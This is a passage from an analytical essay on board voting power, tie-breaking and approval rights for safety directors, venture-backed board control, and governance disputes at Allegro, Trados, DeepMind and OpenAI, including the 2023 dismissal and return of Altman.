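If each member votes for their first choice, all three options get one vote, the chair breaks the tie and the company postpones the release. But the founder and the investor can work out what the chair will do. The chair's vote matters only when the other two disagree, and then whatever the chair chooses wins, so the chair has no reason to vote for anything but postponement. Knowing this, the founder has no reason to vote for a limited release, the founder's last choice, and votes for a full one. If the investor also votes for full release, it wins two to one. Any other vote leads to postponement,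 the investor's last choice, so the investor votes for full release and the chair ends up with the result the chair likes least.

The other two did not need to make a deal. The tie-break made the chair's vote predictable, and the investor could no longer hope for a limited release.

People don't always reason this far. In *Where Power Resides in Committees*, Granic and Wagner (2018) had 96 participants at the University of Konstanz play this game in groups of three. Which option won determined how much each person was paid, for example €17, €12 or €7. Each person played four rounds and never met the same partners twice. In theory the chair's favourite should never have won, but it won 56% of the votes, and 48% in a second experiment with 120 participants in Vienna.

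The chairs in Konstanz rarely used their formal power, because only 14% of votes ended in a three-way tie. In 79% of the chair's wins, at least one other member had voted for the chair's favourite. This was usually the member who ranked it second, as the founder does in the example. That member supported it 43% of the time and lost about €4 in expected earnings by doing so. The member who ranked it last supported it only 6% of the time. Members were more willing to follow a chair who had earned the position by doing well in an earlier task, but this effect had disappeared by the fourth round.

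A tie-breaking vote can therefore also bring a director some deference, but mostly from colleagues who have less to lose. The experiments may overstate this deference because the participants could not talk to one another. A founder and an investor can agree on a position before the meeting, and they have far more than €4 at stake.

The paradox also depends on its assumptions. Braham and Steffen (2007), in *The Chairman's Paradox Revisited*, considered every possible set of preferences for three members and three options. They found that a chair facing strategic colleagues gets the preferred result less often than they do if members always rank one option above another, but does better than they do if members may be indifferent between options. According to Granic's *The Bayesian chair voting game*, the chair's favourite can win even when everyone votes strategically, if the other members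 don't know what the chair wants. The results of a laboratory experiment in the paper closely matched the theory. A safety director is unlikely to benefit much from this uncertainty, because colleagues can usually guess how somebody appointed to look after safety will vote.

### Who writes the motion

Boards seldom choose among three options. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) is based on a year of minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake, all from between 2007 and 2009. The minutes recorded 402 board and committee meetings and 1,422 decisions. Directors had more than one option in only about 1% of the matters they discussed, and the vote was not unanimous in 3.3% of cases.

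When so few votes are divided, a tie-breaker has little to do. The companies were not typical, since ministers appointed the directors and the state fully owned nine of the eleven companies, though Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach point out that directors elsewhere have described similar boards in interviews. The votes may also understate disagreement, because managers may have dropped proposals they expected to lose and directors may have settled their differences before the meeting.

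The person who writes the only motion has power that the index doesn't measure. If management proposes a full release in October and the only alternative is to cancel the product, a director who wants three more months of testing has no motion to vote for. The director can propose one, but then needs a majority to support it.

The index also assumes that voters know what they are voting on. A safety director who sees a favourable summary of the tests will vote for the release, and may cast the deciding vote without having had any real influence on the decision. In the Israeli minutes, boards requested further information or an update on 8% of the matters they discussed. But if the company doesn't have to wait for the directors' consent, it can put the product on sale before they get the information they asked for.

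### How often founders and investors disagree

The most serious omission is the directors' preferences. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) argued in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* that such indices should not be used for the European Union at all, because they ignore preferences and who controls the agenda. Felsenthal and Machover replied that an index is meant to describe only the rules. People who design a constitution should not fit it to the present members' opinions, because members and opinions change. Anyone studying power in practice can add information about preferences later. Shapley and Shubik themselves had called the random orders "just a convenient conceptual device".

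That is a good defence for a council of governments, where alliances change between issues such as fishing and farming, but it is weaker for a company board, where founders and investors both own shares and both usually gain when a product sells well. This shared interest comes from the company's structure, so it will remain when individual directors leave.

Under a simple majority, the independent director on the board of five is decisive whenever the founders and investors disagree. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) restates Philip Straffin's result that each index amounts to a guess about how often they do. The Penrose–Banzhaf figure of 1/2 treats the blocs' votes as separate coin tosses. The Shapley–Shubik figure of 1/3 assumes that some motions are more attractive than others, so votes tend to agree. If each bloc supports a given motion with probability *p*, the two split with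 probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This averages 1/3 when every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

For profitable products, *p* is probably close to 1. If each bloc independently supports 95% of the releases that management proposes, they disagree on 9.5% of them. The director is then decisive less than a third as often as the Shapley–Shubik index suggests, and even less often if the two blocs tend to doubt the same products.

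### A tie-break and an approval right

Suppose management proposes twenty releases over several years. The founders and investors both want eighteen and disagree about two. The independent director believes three releases are unsafe, all of them among the eighteen. A tie-breaking vote lets the director decide only the two disputed releases, so the director can't stop any of the three. The director could stop all three with an approval right, under which no release may go ahead unless the director agrees.

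A tie-breaking safety director could decide some dangerous cases, but mostly those where the danger is to shareholders. Investors might oppose a founder who wanted to risk a defect that could bankrupt the company. A fund with stakes in many companies can also accept a gamble that would frighten a founder whose whole fortune is in one. When the harm would fall on strangers and the profit would go to the company, founders and investors have little reason to disagree, and a tie-breaking vote is of no use when they agree.

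An approval right also changes what management proposes. For example, the founders might want to release a product at once, while the safety director would like twelve weeks of testing but would accept six. Under a simple majority, the founders propose an immediate release, the investors support it, and the director loses four to one. If the director's consent is necessary, the founders have to offer six weeks, and the motion may then pass unanimously, with no sign of conflict in the minutes. Because the founders write the motion, they can offer six weeks instead of twelve, but they cannot offer less. The director can also refuse consent until the full test results arrive.

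A director who can block a release still needs a majority to order a test, start a safety programme or withdraw a product already on sale. A company should limit the right to block to product releases, just as it should limit a supermajority rule to particular decisions. Otherwise the director could hold up a budget or an appointment to win concessions on something else, as the founders of TransPerfect did to each other.

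Even with a limited approval right, one overcautious or poorly informed director could keep a useful product from the public against the judgment of four colleagues. A company might therefore want a way to override the director. But if four of the five votes were enough, the founders and investors could override the director together, and the approval right would be worthless against them. If an outside expert decided on overrides instead, the director would keep some power, because the founders and investors could not make that decision themselves.

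The power to remove the director can defeat an approval right in the same way. If founders and investors can together dismiss the independent director, as they can under the NVCA's model agreement, they could replace a director who refused to approve a release with someone more willing to approve it.

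## What do independent tie-breakers do in venture-backed companies?

Independent directors often hold the deciding seat on a start-up's board, but usually for only part of the company's life. Founders tend to control the board at first and investors later. Many companies pass through a period in between when neither side has a majority.

In 2003, Kaplan and Strömberg made the best-known early count of who controls the boards of venture-backed companies, using the contracts behind more than 200 financing rounds. *Independent Directors and Board Control in Venture Finance* (Broughman, 2008) reports their finding that investors controlled the board in 25% of cases, founders in 14%, and neither side in 61%. Where neither side had control, independent directors held the deciding vote. Some contracts gave investors more seats if the company did badly, which would raise the share of boards they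 controlled to 36% and lower the share that neither side controlled to 52%. Some independent directors would therefore lose the deciding vote when founders and investors had the most to disagree about.

### From founder control to investor control

*Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2020; final version in the *Journal of Finance*, 2026) follows a much larger sample, 7,780 American companies that raised venture capital between 2002 and 2017. Its main source is Form D, a notice that companies file with the US securities regulator within 15 days of first selling shares privately. The form lists the directors and marks the executives among them. Ewens and Malenko combined these filings with a commercial database and looked up the remaining directors by hand. They counted directors as independent if they were not founders or employees and had no affiliation with any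 investor.

| Financing round | Average board size | Investors | Executives | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Second | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Third | 5.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Fourth | 5.8 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Independents sat on 49% of the boards, although the law does not require private companies to have any. Malenko mentions the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which raised billions of dollars with its founder as the only director. The median company added its first independent at about the second funding round, usually along with a new investor director. The typical board then had two executives, two investors and one independent.

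After the first round, executives controlled 48% of boards, investors controlled 20%, and the other 32% had shared control, meaning that neither side had a majority. The proportion with shared control rose to 36% after the second round, but by the fourth round investors controlled 62% of boards. When executives lost control, the board usually moved to shared control. Shared control was less stable than investor control. From one financing year to the next, about 64% of boards with shared control kept it, 31% passed to investors and 5% went back to executives. Investors who had control kept it 89% of the time.

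Founder control of boards became more common over time. Among companies that first raised venture capital in 2003, investors controlled about 60% of boards after the second round, compared with about 25% among companies that first raised it in 2013. The proportion of boards with shared control hardly changed. The data end in 2017, so they leave out the recent boom in AI companies.

These figures only roughly measure independents' power. Ewens and Malenko's shared category includes evenly split boards with no independent. After the first round, an independent held the tie-break on only about 18% of boards, which suggests that nearly half of the shared boards had nobody to break a tie. But they classify a board of two investors, one executive and one independent as investor-controlled. The executive and the independent can together tie a vote on that board, and a tied motion fails, so the independent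 has some power to block that is not reflected in the classification. Ewens and Malenko also count every executive as on the founders' side, including a chief executive whom the investors may have hired to replace the founder.

### Why both sides might want a neutral vote

Broughman explains the independent director's seat with a mathematical model. In the model, an investor funds a founder who has an idea but no money. The two later face a decision that their contract could not settle in advance, such as when to sell the company. The investor cares only about financial returns, while the founder also values things that can't be divided between them, such as the satisfaction of running the business.

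The board has three members: the founder, the investor and an independent. The founder and the investor each propose a course of action. If they propose the same thing, the company does it. If they differ, the independent must pick one of the two proposals.

For example, the investor might want to sell the company now, while the founder wants to sell in eight years. Each side gets 16 points if the sale happens on its preferred date. If the sale is early or late by some number of years, that side loses the square of that number divided by four. A sale in four years therefore gives each side 12 points, while a sale on one side's preferred date gives that side 16 points and the other side none.

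If both sides know that the independent prefers to sell in four years, an extreme proposal will lose. If the investor proposes selling now, the founder can win by proposing seven years, because seven is closer to four than zero is. The investor would do better to propose two years, but the founder could then win with five. The only stable outcome is for both to propose four years, which leaves the independent with nothing to decide.

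Now suppose the independent's favourite date is unknown and equally likely to fall anywhere in the eight years. Both sides still moderate their demands, but less. The investor proposes two years, the founder proposes six, and each wins half the time. If the investor proposed four years instead, it would win five times out of eight, but each win would be worth less, and its expected score would fall from 11 to about 10.1.

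| Who decides | Sale takes place in | Investor's points | Founder's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 8 years | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Investor | 0 years | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Neutral independent, views known | 4 years | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Independent who leans towards the investor, views known | 2 years | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Independent with unknown views | 2 or 6 years | 11 on average | 11 on average | 22 |

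An independent tie-breaker helps before any dispute arises, when the founder is raising money. If the investor will only invest when it expects at least 10 points, a founder who insists on controlling the board gets no funding. The investor could later pay the founder to sell earlier but would gain nothing by it, because Broughman assumes that the founder has all the bargaining power and would charge the full value of the concession. Investor control would secure the funding but leave the founder with nothing. With an independent in the deciding seat, the investor is willing to invest and the founder keeps some protection.

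Payments between the investor and the founder can correct some of the independent's bias. Suppose the independent is known to favour a sale in six years, and moving the date to four would gain the investor five points and lose the founder three. The investor can pay the founder enough to cover the loss and still come out ahead, so the company sells in four years. If the independent favours two years, the founder would have to pay the investor, but the founder has no cash. The founder can offer some of the proceeds from the sale, but these may not be enough. An independent who leans towards the investor can therefore do more lasting damage than one who leans towards the founder.

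In the model, founders keep control when they need little money, share it when they need more, and give it up when they need a great deal. Ewens and Malenko found roughly this order as companies raised successive rounds of funding.

Broughman assumes that the founder and the investor each vote for their own interests, regardless of their fiduciary duties, and that neither can bribe the independent director. The independent is neutral if they give equal weight to the founder's and the investor's interests and no weight to anyone else's. The founder and the investor can outvote the independent if they agree, as the two blocs could on the board of five.

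This makes the tie-breaker much less useful for safety. In this model, a tie-breaker can't secure more caution than the more cautious of the two sides wants. If the founder wants to release a product immediately, the investor wants four weeks of testing and the independent director wants twenty, the investor can propose four. The independent director will prefer four weeks to none, so the investor has no reason to offer more.

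### Evidence of mediation

Ewens and Malenko call this role mediation. If independents are given seats so they can mediate, tie-breaking independents should be more common where founders and investors are more likely to quarrel. To test this, they identified the quarter of investors who had most often replaced chief executives at their earlier companies. When one of these investors joined the first round, the board was 7.5 percentage points more likely to include an independent (the average was 37%), and an independent was 3.4 points more likely to hold the tie-break (the average was 18%). Tie-breaking independents were less common when an investor had backed an earlier company that the founder or chief executive had started or led, perhaps because the two sides already trusted each other.

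These results fit the theory, but they are correlations. Investors who often replace chief executives may choose riskier companies, or may want independents for some other reason. Ewens and Malenko controlled for the investors' experience and the result barely changed, so experience is a less likely explanation, but others remain possible.

After Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet in 2006, many new internet companies no longer had to buy expensive hardware, so they needed less money from investors. Ewens and Malenko used this change to test why founders keep control, comparing the industries that benefited most with the others, before and after. Relative to the others, founder control rose by 6.7 percentage points and investor control fell by 7.3 points in the industries that benefited most. If control would otherwise have changed similarly in both groups, this is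 good evidence that needing less capital helps founders keep the board. The comparison doesn't show what independent directors do once they have a seat.

The data don't record votes or disputes. An independent director who never breaks a tie might have moderated both sides' proposals, as in Broughman's model, or had no effect.

Companies mostly describe their independents as advisers. In *The First Outside Director*, Larcker and Tayan (2020) surveyed 47 private and recently listed companies about the first director they had recruited from outside. When asked where this director had contributed most, 76% of the companies mentioned strategy and 64% mentioned mentoring managers. Only 7% had chosen the director mainly for governance experience, although one respondent wanted a counterweight to the investors. Ewens and Malenko reply that a company that only wanted advice could set up an advisory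 board or invite observers to meetings, without giving anybody a deciding vote. This is a fair point about why the seat exists, but an independent may still spend nearly all their time giving advice.

An independent director's advice probably matters more once investors control the board and the director's vote rarely decides anything. Independents who joined at least five years after the first venture round were more likely to have been senior executives or directors of listed companies, while those who joined earlier were more likely to have founded a company. Among companies approaching a stock market listing, 35% added an independent, compared with 15% of those approaching a sale. A simple explanation is that stock exchanges require listed companies to have a majority of independent directors.

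### Who chooses the neutral director?

Founders and investors usually have to agree on the independent director, as they do under the NVCA's model agreement. Broughman reports that some contracts instead have the common and preferred shareholders vote separately on the choice.

In Larcker and Tayan's survey, somebody on the management side usually identified the first outside director. The founder did so in 55% of companies and a non-founder chief executive in 24%, while board members and investors did so in only 13%. About a third of the companies considered just one candidate. Only 24% said the person they chose had no earlier connection to the company, while 47% reported a connection with a board member and 45% with a manager. Venugopal and Yerramilli also found that network connections help determine who joins the board of an early-stage start-up. However, Larcker and Tayan's sample is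 small, and a company's first outside director does not necessarily hold the deciding vote.

Ewens and Malenko found fewer connections, and almost all of them were with investors. They looked for earlier investments, board seats or venture capital jobs that linked an independent to another director. About 20% of independents had such a link in the first round and 30% by the fourth, but only 1% had one with an executive. Independents who joined before investors took control were less likely to have links with either side. When Ewens and Malenko counted each connected independent as part of the side they were linked to, 10% to 13% of the shared boards became investor-controlled and 1% to 3% became founder-controlled.

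The two studies are hard to reconcile. A founder's former customer or friend could count as a connection in the survey but not appear in venture capital industry records. But Ewens and Malenko also searched for educational, employment and social ties in a small random sample, and found no relevant ones they had missed. The safest reading is that founders often know the independent director personally, while the ties that might affect the director's career are mostly with investors.

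Broughman argues that the hope of further board seats keeps independents impartial. They need a good reputation with both founders and investors, since either side can veto an appointment. Arbitrators who consistently favour one side similarly risk losing future work. However, a venture fund fills seats at many companies and a founder may fill only one or two, so the investors' good opinion could matter more to an independent.

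Independents may not get repeat seats often enough for either argument to matter much. The average independent in Ewens and Malenko's data held only 1.16 such seats over a career. They reasonably infer that independents have little reason to court investors, but the figure also weakens Broughman's argument that the hope of future seats makes independents impartial. Investors can also reward a director in other ways, such as with a job at another of their companies or a chance to invest in their funds.

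### Removing a founder: *Klaassen v. Allegro*

Kaplan and Strömberg expected independents to side with investors as a founder's performance worsened. In their view, an independent's seat works like a clause that transfers control to the investors in bad times. Broughman replies that this makes sense only when there are two choices, because with more, the independent may prefer a compromise that neither side would have picked. Broughman accepts that the existing data fit both explanations. Dismissing a chief executive is close to a yes-or-no decision, so it leaves less room for compromise than choosing the date of a sale.

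Eldon Klaassen founded Allegro, which made software for energy traders, and owned most of its common stock. In 2012 the board consisted of Klaassen, two representatives of the investors and two outside directors. The investors' representatives needed the support of at least one outside director to dismiss Klaassen as chief executive. On November 1, both outside directors joined them in dismissing him, and the board replaced him with one of those outside directors, Raymond Hood.

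Klaassen later sued, arguing that the other directors had deceptively hidden their plan before the meeting. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against him in March 2014. It held that directors need no advance notice of what a regular board meeting will discuss. The court also held that any deception would have made the decision open to challenge, not automatically void, and that Klaassen had lost the right to challenge it by going along with the change for months.

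The outside directors had power and used it against the founder. Klaassen's majority of the common stock did not help, because the board appoints the chief executive. The ruling concerned procedure, so it does not establish whether the outside directors were neutral. But an independent director who might become the next chief executive has a personal interest in whether the job falls vacant, and a voting agreement could bar the tie-breaker from taking the post.

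### A sale that left common shareholders nothing: *In re Trados*

Founders and investors can also disagree about selling a company, because preferred shareholders get paid first. Trados, a maker of translation software, had promised its preferred shareholders $57.9 million in a sale. In 2005 the board agreed to sell the company to a British competitor, SDL, for $60 million. Managers received the first $7.8 million under a bonus plan. The preferred shareholders received the remaining $52.2 million, and the common shareholders received nothing. Without the bonus plan, the common shareholders would have received $2.1 million.

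A common shareholder sued, and in 2013 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster found that six of the seven directors were not both disinterested and independent. Three came from investment funds that held preferred stock, and two were managers who received bonuses from the sale. The sixth, Joseph Prang, would have seemed independent from his job title alone, because he was neither a manager nor a representative of a fund. But he had a long business relationship with Sequoia Capital, one of the venture firms involved, had invested in its funds, and had run another company that it backed.

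Because most of the board had a conflict, the directors had to prove that the deal was entirely fair. Laster criticised them for failing to consider the common shareholders' interests separately, set up an independent committee or ask the common shareholders for a separate vote. The directors still won, because Laster concluded that Trados had no realistic prospect of growing enough to pay off the preferred shareholders and leave something over. The common stock therefore had no economic value before the sale, and it was fair for the common shareholders to receive nothing.

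*Trados* also complicates the idea of a neutral director like Broughman's, who gives equal weight to both sides. Under that ruling, directors must honour the preferred shareholders' contractual rights, but beyond those rights they should generally put the common shareholders first. Corporate Board Member's *VC Funds Face Risk Appointing Representatives To Board* also warns that a fund's representative owes a duty to the common shareholders, even if the fund would prefer a quick sale. Founders and employees own much of the common stock, so the law may require an independent to favour them in a dispute like this one. Independents also usually receive common stock as pay, as Ewens and Malenko point out, so they would lose money in a sale that paid only the preferred shareholders.

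Control of the board seems to affect who gets paid when a venture-backed company is sold. Ewens and Malenko cite research by Broughman and Jesse Fried on such sales. When investors did not control the board, common shareholders were more likely to receive something before the investors had collected everything their contracts promised. Investors who lack a majority have to win over other directors, and they can do so by giving up part of their own payment.

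The funds at Trados had only three of the seven seats, so they too needed support from other directors. The bonus plan gave the two managers a reason to vote for the sale. Their votes brought the total to five, so the funds did not need the vote of the one director the court had not found to be conflicted.

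## Does winning the board vote settle the matter?

A board's decision binds the company, but employees can resign and investors can put their money elsewhere. Measures of voting power don't account for either response. The founders of DeepMind, the British AI lab that Google bought in 2014, spent years seeking more independence from Google but never got a board that could provide it. OpenAI had a board on which independent directors could prevail. In November 2023, the three independent directors helped dismiss the chief executive, but within days he had returned and two of them had lost their seats.

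### The board DeepMind never got

The main account of DeepMind's talks with Google is Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which the magazine Colossus excerpted as "Project Mario". Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the think tank where Mallaby works. The book may therefore cover the lab's side of the dispute more fully than Google's.

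In 2015, Google raised the idea of a nine-member board for DeepMind, with three members from the lab, three from Google's new parent company Alphabet, and three independents. DeepMind's founders wanted outside oversight because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google had an interest in keeping the research it was paying for.

The independents could have settled disputes between the lab and its owner, Alphabet, as they could on a board of nine split evenly between founders, investors and independents. Alphabet would have held only a third of the seats, but unless the plan also limited its rights as owner, it could have replaced the directors or cut the lab's budget after losing a vote.

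The talks went on for years, and Google ended them in 2021 without creating such a board. They most likely failed because DeepMind had too little to bargain with. It depended on Alphabet for money and computing power, and only Alphabet could grant the independence it wanted. As AI became more valuable, Alphabet also had more to lose by sharing control.

The lab has since become less separate. Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, in 2023. In a statement for the 2024 financial year, the original British company, DeepMind, reported that other Alphabet companies directly employ its workforce. Its management gives information on research collaborations and compliance to both Alphabet's board and DeepMind's own directors. Even a DeepMind board made up entirely of independent directors would have limited authority over the workforce, because other companies employ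 it.

Hassabis stopped running the lab in August 2026 and became chief scientist of Alphabet, which owns it. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, would run it and report to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Capacity reported that Hassabis also became the lab's chairman and that Kavukcuoglu did not get the title of chief executive.

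Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to co-found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate scientific and engineering research. Fortune (2026) reported that Dean thinks working outside a public company allows decisions that don't purely serve the company's financial interests. But Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its cloud computing, so the new company may also find it hard to act against Alphabet's wishes.

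### Four votes out of six

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it added a for-profit company that could take investors' money, but the non-profit's board still governed both. That board had six members in November 2023.

| Director | Position | Voted to remove Altman | On the board just after Altman's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | No | No |
| Greg Brockman | President and chair of the board | No | No |
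| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Yes | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Independent; chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Yes | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Independent; technology entrepreneur | Yes | No |
| Helen Toner | Independent; AI policy researcher at Georgetown University | Yes | No |

These independent directors were formally in a much stronger position than the one on a typical start-up board. No investor had a seat, and a non-profit has no shareholders who could vote the directors out. They also held no equity in OpenAI, as OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced the dismissal, so they met even the strictest test of independence.

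With all six directors voting, the three independents needed a fourth vote for a majority, and Sutskever, an employee and co-founder, provided it. On Friday, November 17, the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which had hindered their work, and that they had lost confidence in him. The announcement gave no examples.

Brockman lost his seat the same day, which left four directors. The independents now had three of the four votes and no longer needed Sutskever's. He changed sides on the Monday, but The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that the other three were still holding out. They later agreed to Altman's return even though they still had enough votes to block it.

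### From Friday to Tuesday

The technology news site GeekWire later reconstructed those days in detail from court documents. On Thursday night, the directors told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive. Murati warned Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, only 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. Brockman and several senior researchers resigned that Friday.

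By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. On Sunday, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. The same day, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered to hire Altman and key members of his team. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. OpenAI announced his return on Tuesday night.

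The new board consisted of D'Angelo, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, as chair. The old directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman stayed off the board at first, and an outside law firm was to review what had happened. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer but gave up the position in July 2024. Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024) reported that the company no longer considered the seat necessary.

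### Why the staff could leave

Many OpenAI employees were about to sell some of their shares. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, was leading the purchase, which valued the company at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor, in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, reported that by Saturday three former employees who had planned to take part expected the sale to fail or the price to fall. According to CNBC (2023), Altman's return made it possible for the sale to go ahead at the original valuation.

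Employees who quit a start-up ordinarily risk losing their unvested shares, but Microsoft was prepared to cover that loss for the OpenAI team. Nadella later confirmed an estimate of roughly $25 billion for taking on the team, enough to match their pay and unvested shares. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, gives a figure of up to $29 billion from Nadella's testimony.

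Suppose an engineer had OpenAI shares worth $2 million at the planned price. If Altman returned, the engineer could sell some of them. If he did not and most colleagues left, the shares might be worth very little, but Microsoft would probably make up the difference. Signing the letter made Altman's return more likely and would do the engineer little harm if he didn't return, so the engineer had good reason to sign even without an opinion of Altman.

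Money and concern about safety both motivated people to sign. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. The directors had therefore lost the support of at least some people who shared their concerns.

The letter accused the directors of saying that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission (AP, 2023). A non-profit set up to make AI safe could defend that position if closing the company would stop dangerous work. But the researchers would have taken their knowledge to Microsoft and continued the work there, under a board that answers to ordinary shareholders, and OpenAI's board would have had no power over what they did.

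Nobody knows how many of the 747 would have left. Altman told staff afterwards that OpenAI had not lost a single employee, and Nadella testified that hiring them was not his preferred outcome. But the directors had to decide before they could find out, and a mistake would have been very hard to reverse.

### Microsoft's influence without a vote

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but certain major decisions needed its approval. A 2019 agreement required the consent of investors who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. These decisions included mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure. GeekWire's account does not list the choice of chief executive among them, and Microsoft's influence that weekend came mainly from its offer of jobs.

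The approval right may still have narrowed the directors' options. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports from the trial that, after dismissing Altman, the directors met with the rival AI company Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. This could have given them a new chief executive who brought his own research team. But if the merger involved the for-profit company, it would probably have needed Microsoft's consent.

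Microsoft's executives also influenced the choice of new directors. On the Tuesday, Altman texted them to ask about possible candidates. In an unredacted copy of the messages, which GeekWire described in 2026, Nadella and his colleagues approved some names and rejected others. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and to the investor Bing Gordon, because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board four months later.

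Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. That was formally true, and Microsoft didn't always get its way. Its president, Brad Smith, called Summers "too risky", but Summers was appointed. Still, before the deal was done, Altman asked Microsoft whether it could "live with" the proposed board. Microsoft had a say without a vote because its offer of jobs had made the staff's threat to leave credible.

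When a lawyer asked why none of his candidates had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

### What the outside review concluded

The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024 but, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, not the full report. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and had described their reasons accurately in public. It attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown of trust between him and the board, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

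The firm also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. They expected his removal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale considered that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This is weaker than a finding that the directors were wrong to remove him, since a board may dismiss a chief executive even when it is not obliged to.

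Taylor and Summers oversaw the review, and Altman had proposed both of them as directors while negotiating his return. That is a reason for caution about their decision to express full confidence in him and restore his board seat, but less reason to doubt the findings in the old board's favour, which they had no obvious motive to invent. Toner and McCauley responded that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman*, 2024).

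### What the trial added

In spring 2026, several of the people involved testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, claimed that the defendants had betrayed the company's charitable mission, and his lawyers used Altman's dismissal as evidence of dishonesty.

Sutskever testified that he had been thinking for at least a year about removing Altman. At the board's request, he had written a 52-page document that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. His criticism is more credible because he still owned OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion, which gave him a financial reason not to damage the company. He said he reversed his vote because he believed that otherwise "the company would be destroyed", according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*.

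Newsday reported that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause. McCauley spoke of lies, resistance to oversight and repeated crises, at a time when she thought the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Her account can be reconciled with WilmerHale's finding that product safety was not the board's reason. The directors were not objecting to a particular product, but they could hardly oversee any product's safety if they did not trust the chief executive's reports.

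Altman acknowledged "misunderstandings" but denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Quartz (2026) reported that he complained the directors had given him almost no justification. The court never decided who was right. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims on May 18. Bloomberg Law described the case as heading to appeal with its core claims untested.

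### Would better handling have saved the decision?

The directors made such serious mistakes that the episode may be poor evidence about independent boards in general. Sutskever had spent a year on the case against Altman, but the board gave its interim chief executive less than a day to prepare. Sutskever stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know about Microsoft's plans. The board had no permanent successor ready and appointed two interim chief executives in three days.

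Neither Murati nor Shear defended the decision to dismiss Altman. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Murati championed the effort to bring him back, and Shear threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing. Nadella could not get a clear explanation from the directors either, and he called the dismissal "amateur city" in court, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. In their letter, staff complained about the process as well as the result. The directors might have persuaded some employees to wait by publishing a list of examples and naming a respected successor.

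Some of these mistakes would have been hard to avoid. Toner testified that Murati had helped supply the evidence against Altman, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Publishing that evidence could have exposed executives who might soon be working for Altman again. If the board had told Microsoft in advance, Altman could have found out. Microsoft also had a great deal at stake. In January 2023, Smith had projected a $92 billion return on its total investment of $13 billion, GeekWire reported from the trial.

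A slower process could also have failed, because the motion depended on Sutskever, who changed his mind within three days of the vote. If he had done so during a month of hearings, the board would have split three to three and Altman would have kept his job. The directors' haste was a mistake in managing the company, but it may have been the only way to remove Altman with such a narrow majority.

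Allegro's outside directors also helped to dismiss a founder without warning, but that dismissal lasted because the investors supported it and a successor was ready. At OpenAI, the founder, the largest investor and nearly all the staff opposed the independent directors.

Better preparation might have saved the OpenAI directors' decision, but mainly by winning over employees or Microsoft, which a majority of board votes could not do. The directors could have prepared for opposition by securing several months of funding and computing power that did not depend on Microsoft, and by agreeing terms with a successor. Both would have been difficult to arrange without the chief executive's knowledge.

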